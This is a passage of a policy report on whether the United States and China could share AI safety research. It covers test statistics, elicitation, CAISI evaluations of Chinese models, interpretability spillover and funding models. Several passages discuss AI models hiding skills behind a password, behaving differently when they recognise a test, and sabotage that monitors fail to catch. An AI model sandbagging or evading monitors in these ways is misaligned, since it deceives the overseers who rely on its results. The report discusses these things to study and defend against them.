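p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so it would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

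This formula comes from psychology, where researchers use it to compare students, and nobody could use it to build a better AI model. Bucknall and colleagues also think foundational work on the science of evaluation is less likely to expose anything sensitive about existing systems. There is still useful research to do. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, argues that test results are sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing them.

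Basic testing software is nearly as safe. Inspect, the British platform that the network of government institutes used for its pilot exercise, is free to download, and CAISI runs many of its tests on it. The sensitive part is the scaffold, a program that lets a model use tools, keep notes and retry after a mistake. Inspect includes a simple scaffold, which CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company's own scaffold may be much better, and would improve the company's products as well as its test scores.

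How sensitive the questions are depends on their subject. ExploitBench is public, while CAISI keeps its questions about dangerous biology private. As RAND warned, a set of questions can also be used to train a model. To teach a model to attack software, engineers can have it try thousands of tasks, let a program check which attempts worked, and adjust the model to make successful approaches more likely. Forty-one tasks are too few for this, because the model could memorise them. A method for generating thousands of tasks that a computer can score would be far more valuable to a rival.

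The Chinese company Z.ai has already shown how well such training works. It built GLM-5.3 from the same base as GLM-5.2 but trained it on longer and more varied tasks, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 percent a few weeks earlier in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Different testers ran the two evaluations, probably with different settings, so part of the increase may not be real. RAND is still right that a good test resembles a good training exercise, but Z.ai evidently already knows how to build such exercises.

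Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperating on tests of monitoring systems, which watch a model for signs of misbehaviour, would avoid several of the risks of testing the models themselves. For example, the two countries could mix 200 examples of sabotage into a set of harmless transcripts and compare how many each country's monitor caught. The results would reveal nothing about either country's best model, but they would show an attacker which kinds of sabotage the monitors miss.

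### Why elicitation is the sensitive part

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each run the same 100 public hacking tasks on their own best model and report only the score. The American model passes 40. If the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter, the standard error of the pass rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 0.049. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's pass rate on all those tasks is 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or about 30 to 50 percent.

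The Chinese model passes 50, which is 10 points more than the American one, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the totals don't show which model is better. The laboratories could learn more by exchanging results task by task. If the Chinese model passed 14 tasks that the American one failed, and failed 4 that the American one passed, the interval for the difference would narrow to about 2 to 18 points. However, each government would then know which attacks the other's model could carry out.

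This calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. Suppose the American testers spend another month on the model without changing it. They write clearer instructions, let it check its own work and give it five attempts at each task, and it passes 65. The new score is far outside the original interval.

In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent by adding the words "Let's think step by step." Newer models reason this way without being asked, so the phrase now helps little, but prompt wording still affects scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower.

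A rival would want the elicitation method more than the questions or the score, because the method would work immediately on models the rival already has, without new chips. It might also work on many subjects, whereas a hacking question is useful only for hacking. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have built the instruction to think step by step into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Elicitation for dangerous subjects carries a further risk, because criminals could use the same prompts on any model they can download.

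Some methods don't need protecting. Z.ai published its mathematics prompt and CAISI copied it from the company's page, so China has already shared some elicitation advice with the United States without harm. Singer would keep secret only the prompts that draw out sensitive data.

If laboratories kept their methods secret, low scores would still be ambiguous, but a technique from other research could help. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without it. A neutral institute could lock a harmless skill, such as advanced mathematics, in a small model and send copies to laboratories in both countries. Each laboratory would report how well it got the model to perform, and only the institute would know how well the model could do with the password.

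Low scores reported by a laboratory that recovered nine-tenths of the skill would deserve more confidence than those from one that recovered a third, and neither laboratory would have to explain its methods. However, testers who are good at drawing out skill in mathematics may be bad at drawing out skill in biology.

### American tests of Chinese models

Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices could build on the tests of several Chinese models that CAISI has published since September 2025. These tests show how good the methods are and why Beijing might distrust them.

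DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's tests. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

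Public and private tests gave very different pictures of the gap:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public), repairing software | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| PortBench (private), rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 41% | 78% |

The public test may be too easy to separate a good model from an excellent one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern as DeepSeek's model, so the pattern alone doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. Chinese researchers can rerun CAISI's public tests, but they cannot properly investigate the cause because they cannot see PortBench.

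The British government's AI Security Institute provides a partial outside check. It found that downloadable models were closer to the frontier on cyber tasks in 2026 than in 2025, when its internal tests put them 6 to 10 months behind. Britain is an American ally, so its agreement would reassure Washington more than Beijing. Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests are a better example of independent agreement, since Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

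In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot released its parameters. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), lists no Chinese participant. The model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. It never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of attack, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated company network it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

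The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. They based their estimate of its overall hacking skill on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. They also gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, slightly above the 21.4 percent in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. If scores can differ between two reports that share an author, two rival governments will need detailed notes on the test settings to compare theirs.

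Access to models is also uneven. CAISI can download most leading Chinese models and run them on its own servers. It tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Chinese testers can use only the public versions of these US models, if those exist, and would probably underestimate their capabilities.

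Equal treatment would mean giving Chinese testers the same access, which Washington is very unlikely to allow. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation of American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A test of 100 tasks would give testers few answers to copy, but officials would worry about what they did between tasks.

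The political use of the results is a bigger obstacle to trust than the methods. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has since changed its name to include Trump's term "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese official could accept all of CAISI's measurements and still not want it to write a shared test.

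Chinese companies publish their own comparisons. Five weeks after CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, by 84.5 to 83.8 percent. It conceded that GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into attacks. Nobody had verified the figures when CNA reported them.

Politics would also affect tests that expose no secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work together on measuring how often a model produces false or biased content, and on testing models in several languages. But CAISI's first DeepSeek report found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The two governments would have trouble agreeing on the correct answers to questions about Taiwan. Tests for arithmetic errors or invented medical references would be a more realistic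 start.

Better tests might not settle arguments about who is ahead, either. Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up or winning. Qian attributes this partly to anxiety. The British results suggest that some of that anxiety is reasonable, because a country can be behind and still be catching up.

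### What interpretability findings are worth to a developer

Bucknall and colleagues assessed evaluations but did not rate interpretability. RAND says interpretability has improved AI systems in some cases but does not name them. Knowing what the research produces would make the risk easier to judge.

A widely used method is the sparse autoencoder, which works as follows:

1. Researchers run a model on a huge collection of text and record the numbers at one point inside it.
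2. They train a second, simpler network to rebuild each list of numbers by adding together a few patterns from a very large dictionary. The network has to learn a useful dictionary because it may use only a few patterns at a time.
3. For each pattern, they read the passages in which it is strongest and guess what it represents.
4. They strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes as they expected.

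In 2024 Anthropic used this method on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, the model wrote that it was the bridge. They also found patterns related to deception and to security flaws in code, which are more useful for safety. If such patterns were reliable, a developer could watch for the deception pattern while a model was running.

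A rival could do little with the dictionary, since it describes only the model it came from. But making one requires the model's parameters, or at least recordings of its internal activity. In their Foreign Affairs article, Knight and Singer ruled out sharing methods that need this kind of access.

General discoveries about how models work can have wider uses. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues turned this ability into a small test for new designs. They wanted to replace attention, the operation that compares every word in a text with the others, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Existing alternatives did badly on the test, so the team built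 H3, which did almost as well as attention and came close to a standard model at predicting ordinary text.

H3 fits RAND's description closely. The discovery showed the designers which ability their less compute-intensive system lacked, but they still had to work out how to supply it. Such an efficiency gain would matter to a country under chip controls, since needing 20 percent less computing for the same result is equivalent to having 25 percent more chips.

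Researchers had noticed that language models put a great deal of their attention on the first word of a text, whatever it is. In 2025, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba studied this quirk while comparing more than 30 variants of the attention operation. They found that adding a small gate, which lets the model scale down what attention passes on, largely removed the quirk and improved performance. Alibaba then used the gate in its Qwen3-Next model.

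The Qwen team wanted better models from the start, so this was not a spillover from safety research. It does show that studying how a model works internally can be commercially useful, and that Chinese companies can do such work themselves. In this case the team published its work, so American developers can use it.

Other attempts to put interpretability to practical use have disappointed. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared ways of steering two of Google's downloadable models towards a chosen subject. Asking for the subject in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than much simpler detectors at spotting harmful requests, and gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

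Because of these failures, sharing sparse autoencoders is less likely to help a rival, but there is also less reason to share them. If the method improves, it may become more useful to both safety researchers and a rival.

The published cases are a poor guide to how often spillover happens, because companies have good reason to keep quiet about a discovery that made their models cheaper to run, and researchers rarely write papers about findings that led to no improvement. The evidence supports RAND's claim that spillover from interpretability is possible, but it does not show that spillover is common, or that a joint study of a public model would add much to what a rival could learn from published papers.

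### Topics the two sides could accept

The table shows how the people in this dispute would probably regard each topic, judging by the limits they have proposed. Those who want to share nothing would reject every topic, although they could not stop a rival from using what is already public.

| Topic | What a rival would gain | Who would probably accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of testing | Almost nothing | Supporters of joint research and of exchange |
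| Basic testing software | Little, since good software is already public | Supporters of joint research and of exchange |
| Tests of monitoring systems | Some knowledge of what monitors miss | Most supporters of joint research, and Guest and Williams |
| Private questions on cyberattacks or biology | Training material and a target | Almost nobody |
| Advanced elicitation methods | Better performance from its existing models | Almost nobody |
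| Interpretability of downloadable models | Possibly ideas for better designs | Some supporters of joint research, and the Center for American Progress for work on alignment |
| Interpretability of unreleased models | A company's design secrets | Almost nobody |

RAND would be uneasy about most items in the table because it prefers to avoid technical cooperation, but it would have little reason to object to work on the statistics of testing. The main disagreement is over monitoring systems and downloadable models.

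Researchers could test how much exchanging results on monitoring would help someone evade the monitors. They would give one group of testers the results that the two countries planned to exchange, give another group nothing, and ask both to get sabotage past the monitors. If the informed group did much better, the countries could exchange overall catch rates and withhold the list of missed cases.

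Testing how much interpretability research would help a rival would take a longer trial. Pairs of engineering teams would receive the same small model and computing budget. In each pair, one team would also receive unpublished interpretability findings, while the other would have only published work. After three months, an outsider would compare their models on a private test. A team could easily win through greater skill, so the trial would need many pairs, which would make it expensive.

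A cheaper study could examine changes already made to AI models. The designs of downloadable models are public, and developers often explain what they changed and why. Researchers could trace each change in the leading American and Chinese models to its origin and count how many came from safety research. They would miss secret training methods, but they would at least replace RAND's "few cases" with a list.

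None of these studies would address the worry that a shared method could persuade a Chinese power company or army unit to rely on a model, even if the method did not change the model's scores. To find out, American officials would have to watch what those organisations deployed, which they could do only after sharing the method.

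## Who would run joint research, and who would pay

A trial to measure how much shared safety research helps a rival would need a funder and an organisation to run it. Supporters of cooperation have suggested several arrangements, from private meetings to a shared computing centre. Only the private meetings are well established between the United States and China, and foundations pay for most of them.

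### Private meetings

Concordia AI counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Brookings and Tsinghua run one that gathers nearly 40 experts. Its funders are the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, according to Li's essay for China Focus. The Berggruen Institute also worked with the Safe AI Forum to hold the IDAIS meeting in Venice, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) from FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit that was then the forum's parent organisation. Li also lists Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, among the main donors. With so few donors, a change of plan at one foundation could end several meetings.

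The meetings have produced the glossary, the IDAIS statements and some policy papers. In March 2025, for example, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford University institute published a joint paper on AI safety as a global public good. Li's account of the results includes no joint experiment or software. Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the Venice meeting, said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements when writing regulations, but he has an interest in saying so and gave no examples.

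Private money has probably helped the meetings last. Li points out that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on support from the top and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. But meetings require much less from a government than a joint laboratory would, so the dialogue's survival is weak evidence that a laboratory would survive. Foundations cannot protect a project from Beijing, since most Chinese participants work for institutions close to the state. Chan said at a Brookings event in October that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top" (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

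### A working group that starts small

Kimmel suggests that the official dialogue set up a working group on one or two subjects. The group would begin with modest exchanges of information and expand into technical cooperation if those went well. Across his two groups of experts, the topics with the best combined scores for feasibility and value were chemical, biological and nuclear threats; controls on what models reveal about biology; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

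If the group chose biological misuse, each side could discuss cases already in the news at the first meeting. Later, the officials could bring laboratory scientists to compare how each side runs studies that use harmless stand-ins for dangerous experiments. After a year or two, both countries might run the same harmless study. Each step would reveal a little more than the one before, and either government could stop at any point.

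Chan calls a similar approach "selective sharing". At the same event, Sheehan proposed that early exchanges cover how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build a test environment that a model cannot escape. Laboratories in both countries need to solve these problems, and a method for containing a model during tests does little to make it more capable.

Each government would pay its own officials, so money is a small problem compared with staffing. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side, but his department has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and his small staff would have to coordinate many other agencies, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On the Chinese side, the commerce and foreign ministries can attend talks but cannot direct the security, industry and planning agencies.

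In his November speech, Bessent said he expected to exchange good practice on testing AI and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of it, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A working group could start with either topic. Trade officials have moved faster. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi agreed on in May held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By early December the two governments had announced no equivalent for AI.

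An official group would be vulnerable in a crisis. Besides the talks China suspended in 2022, Kimmel mentions two earlier pullbacks, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. The Geneva dialogue ended without a crisis when the American presidency changed hands. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to the dialogue's staff, who were diplomats and White House officials without technical capacity or authority over advanced models. Permanent technical staff might have kept some contact going, but Trump's lack of interest could have ended the talks anyway.

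### Joint tests by the two institutes

CAISI is the obvious American partner for joint tests. Its nearest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), and presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name, as given by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), means "AI development and safety research network", and "network" describes it more accurately than "association".

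The association's members include a Tsinghua governance institute, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two think tanks tied to the industry ministry. The Asia Society points out that the association does not test models itself, though several members do. CAISI, a government agency, has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. In practice, CAISI would therefore have to work with one member of the association. Shanghai AI Lab is a strong candidate because it has already published tests of 18 models. The Beijing Academy would be an awkward choice because the US government has put it on the Entity List.

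Neither partner could promise much on its government's behalf. CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot order a company to hand one over. Its position is also unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing evaluations, although it published its report on Kimi K3 with the British institute in July. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, so Chinese researchers might hesitate to show it their work.

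A joint test could begin with a public test and a model that anyone can download. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab would each run the test and compare scores, without either seeing a secret model or question. Suppose the model completed 40 of 100 tasks for CAISI's testers and 55 for the Chinese testers. Since the model and tasks were the same, the gap would have to come from chance, the settings or greater skill at drawing out the model's abilities. The two laboratories could find out how far to trust each other's scores, but the one with the lower score would want to know how the other had got its result.

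The American and British institutes went further in 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such exercises may give a partner privileged access to the models and testing systems, and that the partner could compromise either. The United States and China are therefore very unlikely to test unreleased models together.

Some of the best American testers would also be hard to involve. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear dangers may be the easiest early subjects for technical exchange, because neither country wants that knowledge to spread. But much of the American work on testing models for nuclear risks is classified, so the exchange might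 have to begin with biology.

The government institutes that already run joint tests could also host joint US–China research. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has refocused on the science of testing, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. China is not a member, but the network could invite a Chinese laboratory to take part in one exercise led by the British or Singaporean institute. The US government would have to agree.

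### A neutral host

Singapore has the best record as a host. Its government held and paid for the conference that led to the first *Singapore Consensus* (2025), whose planning committee included Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Li counts 88 signatories. These meetings have so far produced lists of research priorities. A laboratory for joint experiments would need a much larger and longer commitment.

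A host could run tests that need secret files from both rivals, without showing either side the other's files. Suppose American testers have a private set of questions and a Chinese company has an unreleased model. Each loads its files onto a machine in Singapore with no outside connection. The machine runs the test and releases only the total score, and Singaporean staff then destroy the storage disks. Both the 2025 consensus and the edition by Casper and Mindermann list secure evaluation infrastructure as a research priority.

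This arrangement would require each side to trust that nobody had tampered with the machine and that the Singaporean staff would not favour the other side. The two countries would probably need to inspect the machine together, or build it together, before either loaded anything valuable onto it. They could practise first with a public model and questions that both had already seen.

China has its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Shanghai-based organization has 29 founding signatories, but no major Western democracy has joined, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). It mainly offers infrastructure and training to developing countries. Washington would be very unlikely to accept it as a neutral host for tests of American models.

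### Funds, a computing cluster and paired grants

The IDAIS Venice statement calls for "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. If that spending were $100 billion a year, even 1 percent would be $1 billion. The statement lists companies among those who should help establish the funds, along with states, philanthropists and experts. But where it discusses independence, it names only governments and philanthropists as funders of the research.

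The Venice signatories did not say who would manage the funds, how much each country would pay or who would choose the projects. The closest existing model is probably the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute started in July 2025 with about £15 million from government bodies, companies and philanthropists in several countries. It shows that such donors can work together, but China was not among them, and the sum was far less than the signatories wanted.

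A single fund that paid researchers in both countries would have to send money across borders. American officials would ask who in China received it, and Chinese officials would ask similar questions about foreign money entering their universities. The Venice text refers to "a series" of funds, so each country could have its own, with common rules for publishing results. This would avoid most payments between the countries.

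Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared computing cluster for safety research, which the participating states would develop and maintain together, much as CERN's member states do with their physics laboratory. They argue that sharing a system makes it easier to detect a partner's progress towards a decisive advantage, but warn that a partner could misuse the machines. Somebody would also have to decide who got time on them, and the owner of the site could cut off the others' access.

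The cost of a joint cluster depends on its purpose. If an advanced chip costs about $30,000, 1,000 of them would cost $30 million, before the building, electricity and staff. The 100 chips in the earlier example of a trusted cluster for checking a training run would cost $3 million. A first trial of verification would therefore need only a small cluster, while research on the largest models would need a far more expensive one. Any Chinese use of the newest American chips would depend on export rules. No group of governments that includes both countries has begun to build such a cluster.

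Paired grants would avoid most of these difficulties. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) could publish the same call for proposals, choose projects together and each pay only the researchers in its own country. The two agencies have funded paired projects before, on subjects such as biodiversity, and each government paid for its own side of the Clean Energy Research Center. Neither the Venice signatories nor Bucknall and colleagues ask for paired grants in AI safety by name, and neither agency has offered any.

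Plenty of Chinese researchers would apply. Chinese researchers published 50 to 60 papers on AI safety a month by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023, according to Concordia AI's database, cited in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Speakers at one Chinese AI safety event wanted to send students to research centres abroad and bring foreign researchers to their own. A paired grant could include such exchanges, but the added contact between the teams would increase worries about spying.

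### One paired grant from start to finish

Suppose the two agencies want an open-source tool that detects AI training from the current in a chip's power cables, like the detectors that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson built. They used Nvidia's H200, which China can buy under licence, according to Bessent in AsiaOne, so both teams could work on the same chip. The call for proposals would limit the project to public models and exclude data from companies.

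| Step | What happens | What crosses the border |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | The agencies agree on the subject, rules and budget | Drafts of the call |
| Application | An American and a Chinese team write one plan, and each sends it to its own agency | The plan and the researchers' CVs |
| Review | Experts in each country score the plans, and the agencies compare lists | The titles of the approved plans |
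| Payment | Each agency pays its own team, which buys its own equipment | Nothing |
| Development | The teams write the tool in public and record a small public model on their own chips | Code, recordings and whatever the engineers tell each other |
| Attack | Both teams and outside experts try to hide training from the tool | The flaws that people choose to report |
| Publication | The teams publish the code, the recordings and the attacks that worked | The whole tool, to every country |

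Requiring approval from an agency in each country could eliminate nearly every project. If each agency approved one plan in five and the two panels judged independently, both would approve only 4 percent, or two of 50 applications. In practice the panels would approve more of the same plans, since some plans are plainly better than others. A single panel with members from both countries would avoid the problem, but its reviewers would also see all the other country's rejected ideas.

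During development the teams would have to guard against a planted flaw, such as the few bad recordings that blinded Kimpson's detector. They could train two copies of the detector, one on American recordings and one on Chinese recordings, and test both on the same disguised training. If one copy missed a disguise that the other caught, the engineers would look for the cause in the recordings. This check would not find a flaw in the code, which both copies would share. The outside experts would look for those flaws, and each agency could pay rewards to the experts in its own country.

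The attack stage is the riskiest for a government that hopes to rely on the tool, because a team that found a way to hide training could tell its own government and leave the flaw out of the published list. Neither agency could prevent this, so each government would still need to attack the finished tool privately.

Agreeing on the call might take six months, and applications and review another nine. If the work then took two years, the final paper would appear more than three years after the agencies' first meeting, when the H200 would be an old chip. The code would be public from the start, so inspectors could try early versions before then. Each team might need about $2 million. If a political crisis stopped all contact halfway through, each team would still have its grant and a full copy of the code, and could finish its own version.

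### Choosing between the arrangements

The arrangements differ widely in how much they would cost and reveal. The table's estimates are rough because the two countries have a long record only with the private meetings.

| Arrangement | What a rival could see | Cost to each side | Time needed to start | In a political crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private meetings | What the experts choose to say | Low, and foundations pay | Already running | Have continued so far |
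| Official working group | Information that officials have vetted | Low | Months, once leaders agree | Would probably stop |
| Joint tests by institutes | Little for public models, a great deal for unreleased ones | Low to moderate | About a year | Would probably stop |
| Neutral host | Scores only, if the machine is secure | Moderate | One to two years | Might continue with private researchers |
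| Verification funds | Published research | Whatever donors agree to give | A year or more | Might continue if donors are varied |
| Shared cluster | Other users' activity and some details of the hardware | High | Several years | One side could lose access |
| Paired grants | Code, recordings and engineers' know-how | A few million dollars | One to two years | Each team could finish alone |

Paired grants and verification funds would be most useful to supporters of joint research, since both could pay for engineers from the two countries to work on the same tool. A shared cluster would give the engineers more computing power, but a crisis could leave the whole expensive facility in one country's hands, so it makes sense only after a smaller project has succeeded.

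People who prefer that the two countries do separate research and exchange results could use the working group and the private meetings almost immediately. They could also adapt paired grants so that each team builds its own detector and meets the other only to compare results. Planted flaws and misunderstandings would take longer to find, but the engineers would have much less contact. A neutral host would also help, because it would let the two sides compare scores that they could not otherwise check.

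Critics who would share nothing could still support a purely American fund for verification research. The tools would help the United States check Chinese claims if the two governments ever signed an agreement, and American officials could decide later whether to publish the tools. Chinese officials would probably insist on examining or rebuilding American tools that their own engineers had not helped to build before allowing them into a data centre. Many of these critics would also accept a working group if it dealt only with incidents and shared no research.

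## What earlier joint technical work between rivals achieved

Governments have long been reluctant to rely on a rival's instruments. In the 1980s that reluctance kept two US–Soviet treaties from taking effect until scientists from both countries tested their instruments side by side. Supporters of joint AI research often cite that experiment, while critics are more likely to cite the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories, which ended in an espionage scandal.

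### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

Two treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in 1974 and 1976, limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, according to *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science. The two governments disagreed about how to check the limit. Seismologists can estimate an explosion's size from the shaking it causes at distant stations, but explosions of the same size produce stronger signals in some places than in others. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, a legal test of 120 kilotons might look like an illegal one of 180.

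The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX for measuring the size of underground nuclear tests. Engineers lower a cable into the ground near the bomb, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the shock wave crushes and shortens it. In the same rock, a larger explosion crushes the cable faster. American officials considered this the more accurate method, but it required sending American engineers to the Soviet test site.

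In December 1987 the US and Soviet governments agreed to try the methods each side proposed for measuring nuclear explosions. Each would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both teams brought their own equipment to both explosions, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

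An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the Nevada explosion cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the instruments (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*). The Americans also brought home rock cores from the Soviet site, the first Soviet geological data they had seen. Such data help seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the shaking it causes. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used seismic signals to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, within the agreed range.

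The White House wanted the experiment to persuade the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX, according to a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). In 1990 the two governments agreed on procedures for measuring each other's larger tests on site, and both treaties took effect. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists with making ratification possible. They clearly helped, but Mikhail Gorbachev was already improving relations with Washington, and both governments wanted the treaties. The two countries then made little use of the procedures, because the Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992.

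Participants thought the contact itself was more important. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. His colleague Evgeny Avrorin said the two sides came to trust each other by working step by step. These recollections are some of the best evidence that joint technical work builds trust between rivals, although they come from people who were proud of what they had done. They also concern joint testing, for which each country had built its own instruments, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether rivals need to build a tool together.

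### Locks on nuclear weapons

The American transfer of nuclear locks to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s involved much less contact, with no joint laboratory and hardly any spending. The locks, known as permissive action links, prevent anyone without the right code from detonating a weapon. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in 1962. Bucknall and colleagues say the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets.

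Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, argues that the complexity of nuclear safety technologies explains much of why the United States has shared some and withheld others. An expert can explain the idea of a simple device and leave the other country to build it, but a complicated system has to fit the weapon or site it protects, so experts must work closely together, which requires much more trust. Ding notes that the United States shared safety technologies with the Soviet Union in the 1960s and with Russia from the 1990s, but was reluctant to help China and Pakistan.

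Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, brought a Chinese request for the locks back to Washington in the early 1980s. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Agnew thought this very short-sighted. By 1994, scientists at Los Alamos believed that China might have got help with locks from Russia instead. They also suspected that a conventional explosive going off by accident in a Chinese warhead could set off a nuclear explosion.

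The lock case was a successful technical transfer, though RAND cites it in arguing for avoiding technical cooperation with China on AI. The case better supports sharing safety ideas that a rival can use without further help. These might include a test for whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. A tamper-proof machine for rerunning another country's AI training is closer to the complicated systems Ding describes.

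### Exchanges between weapons laboratories

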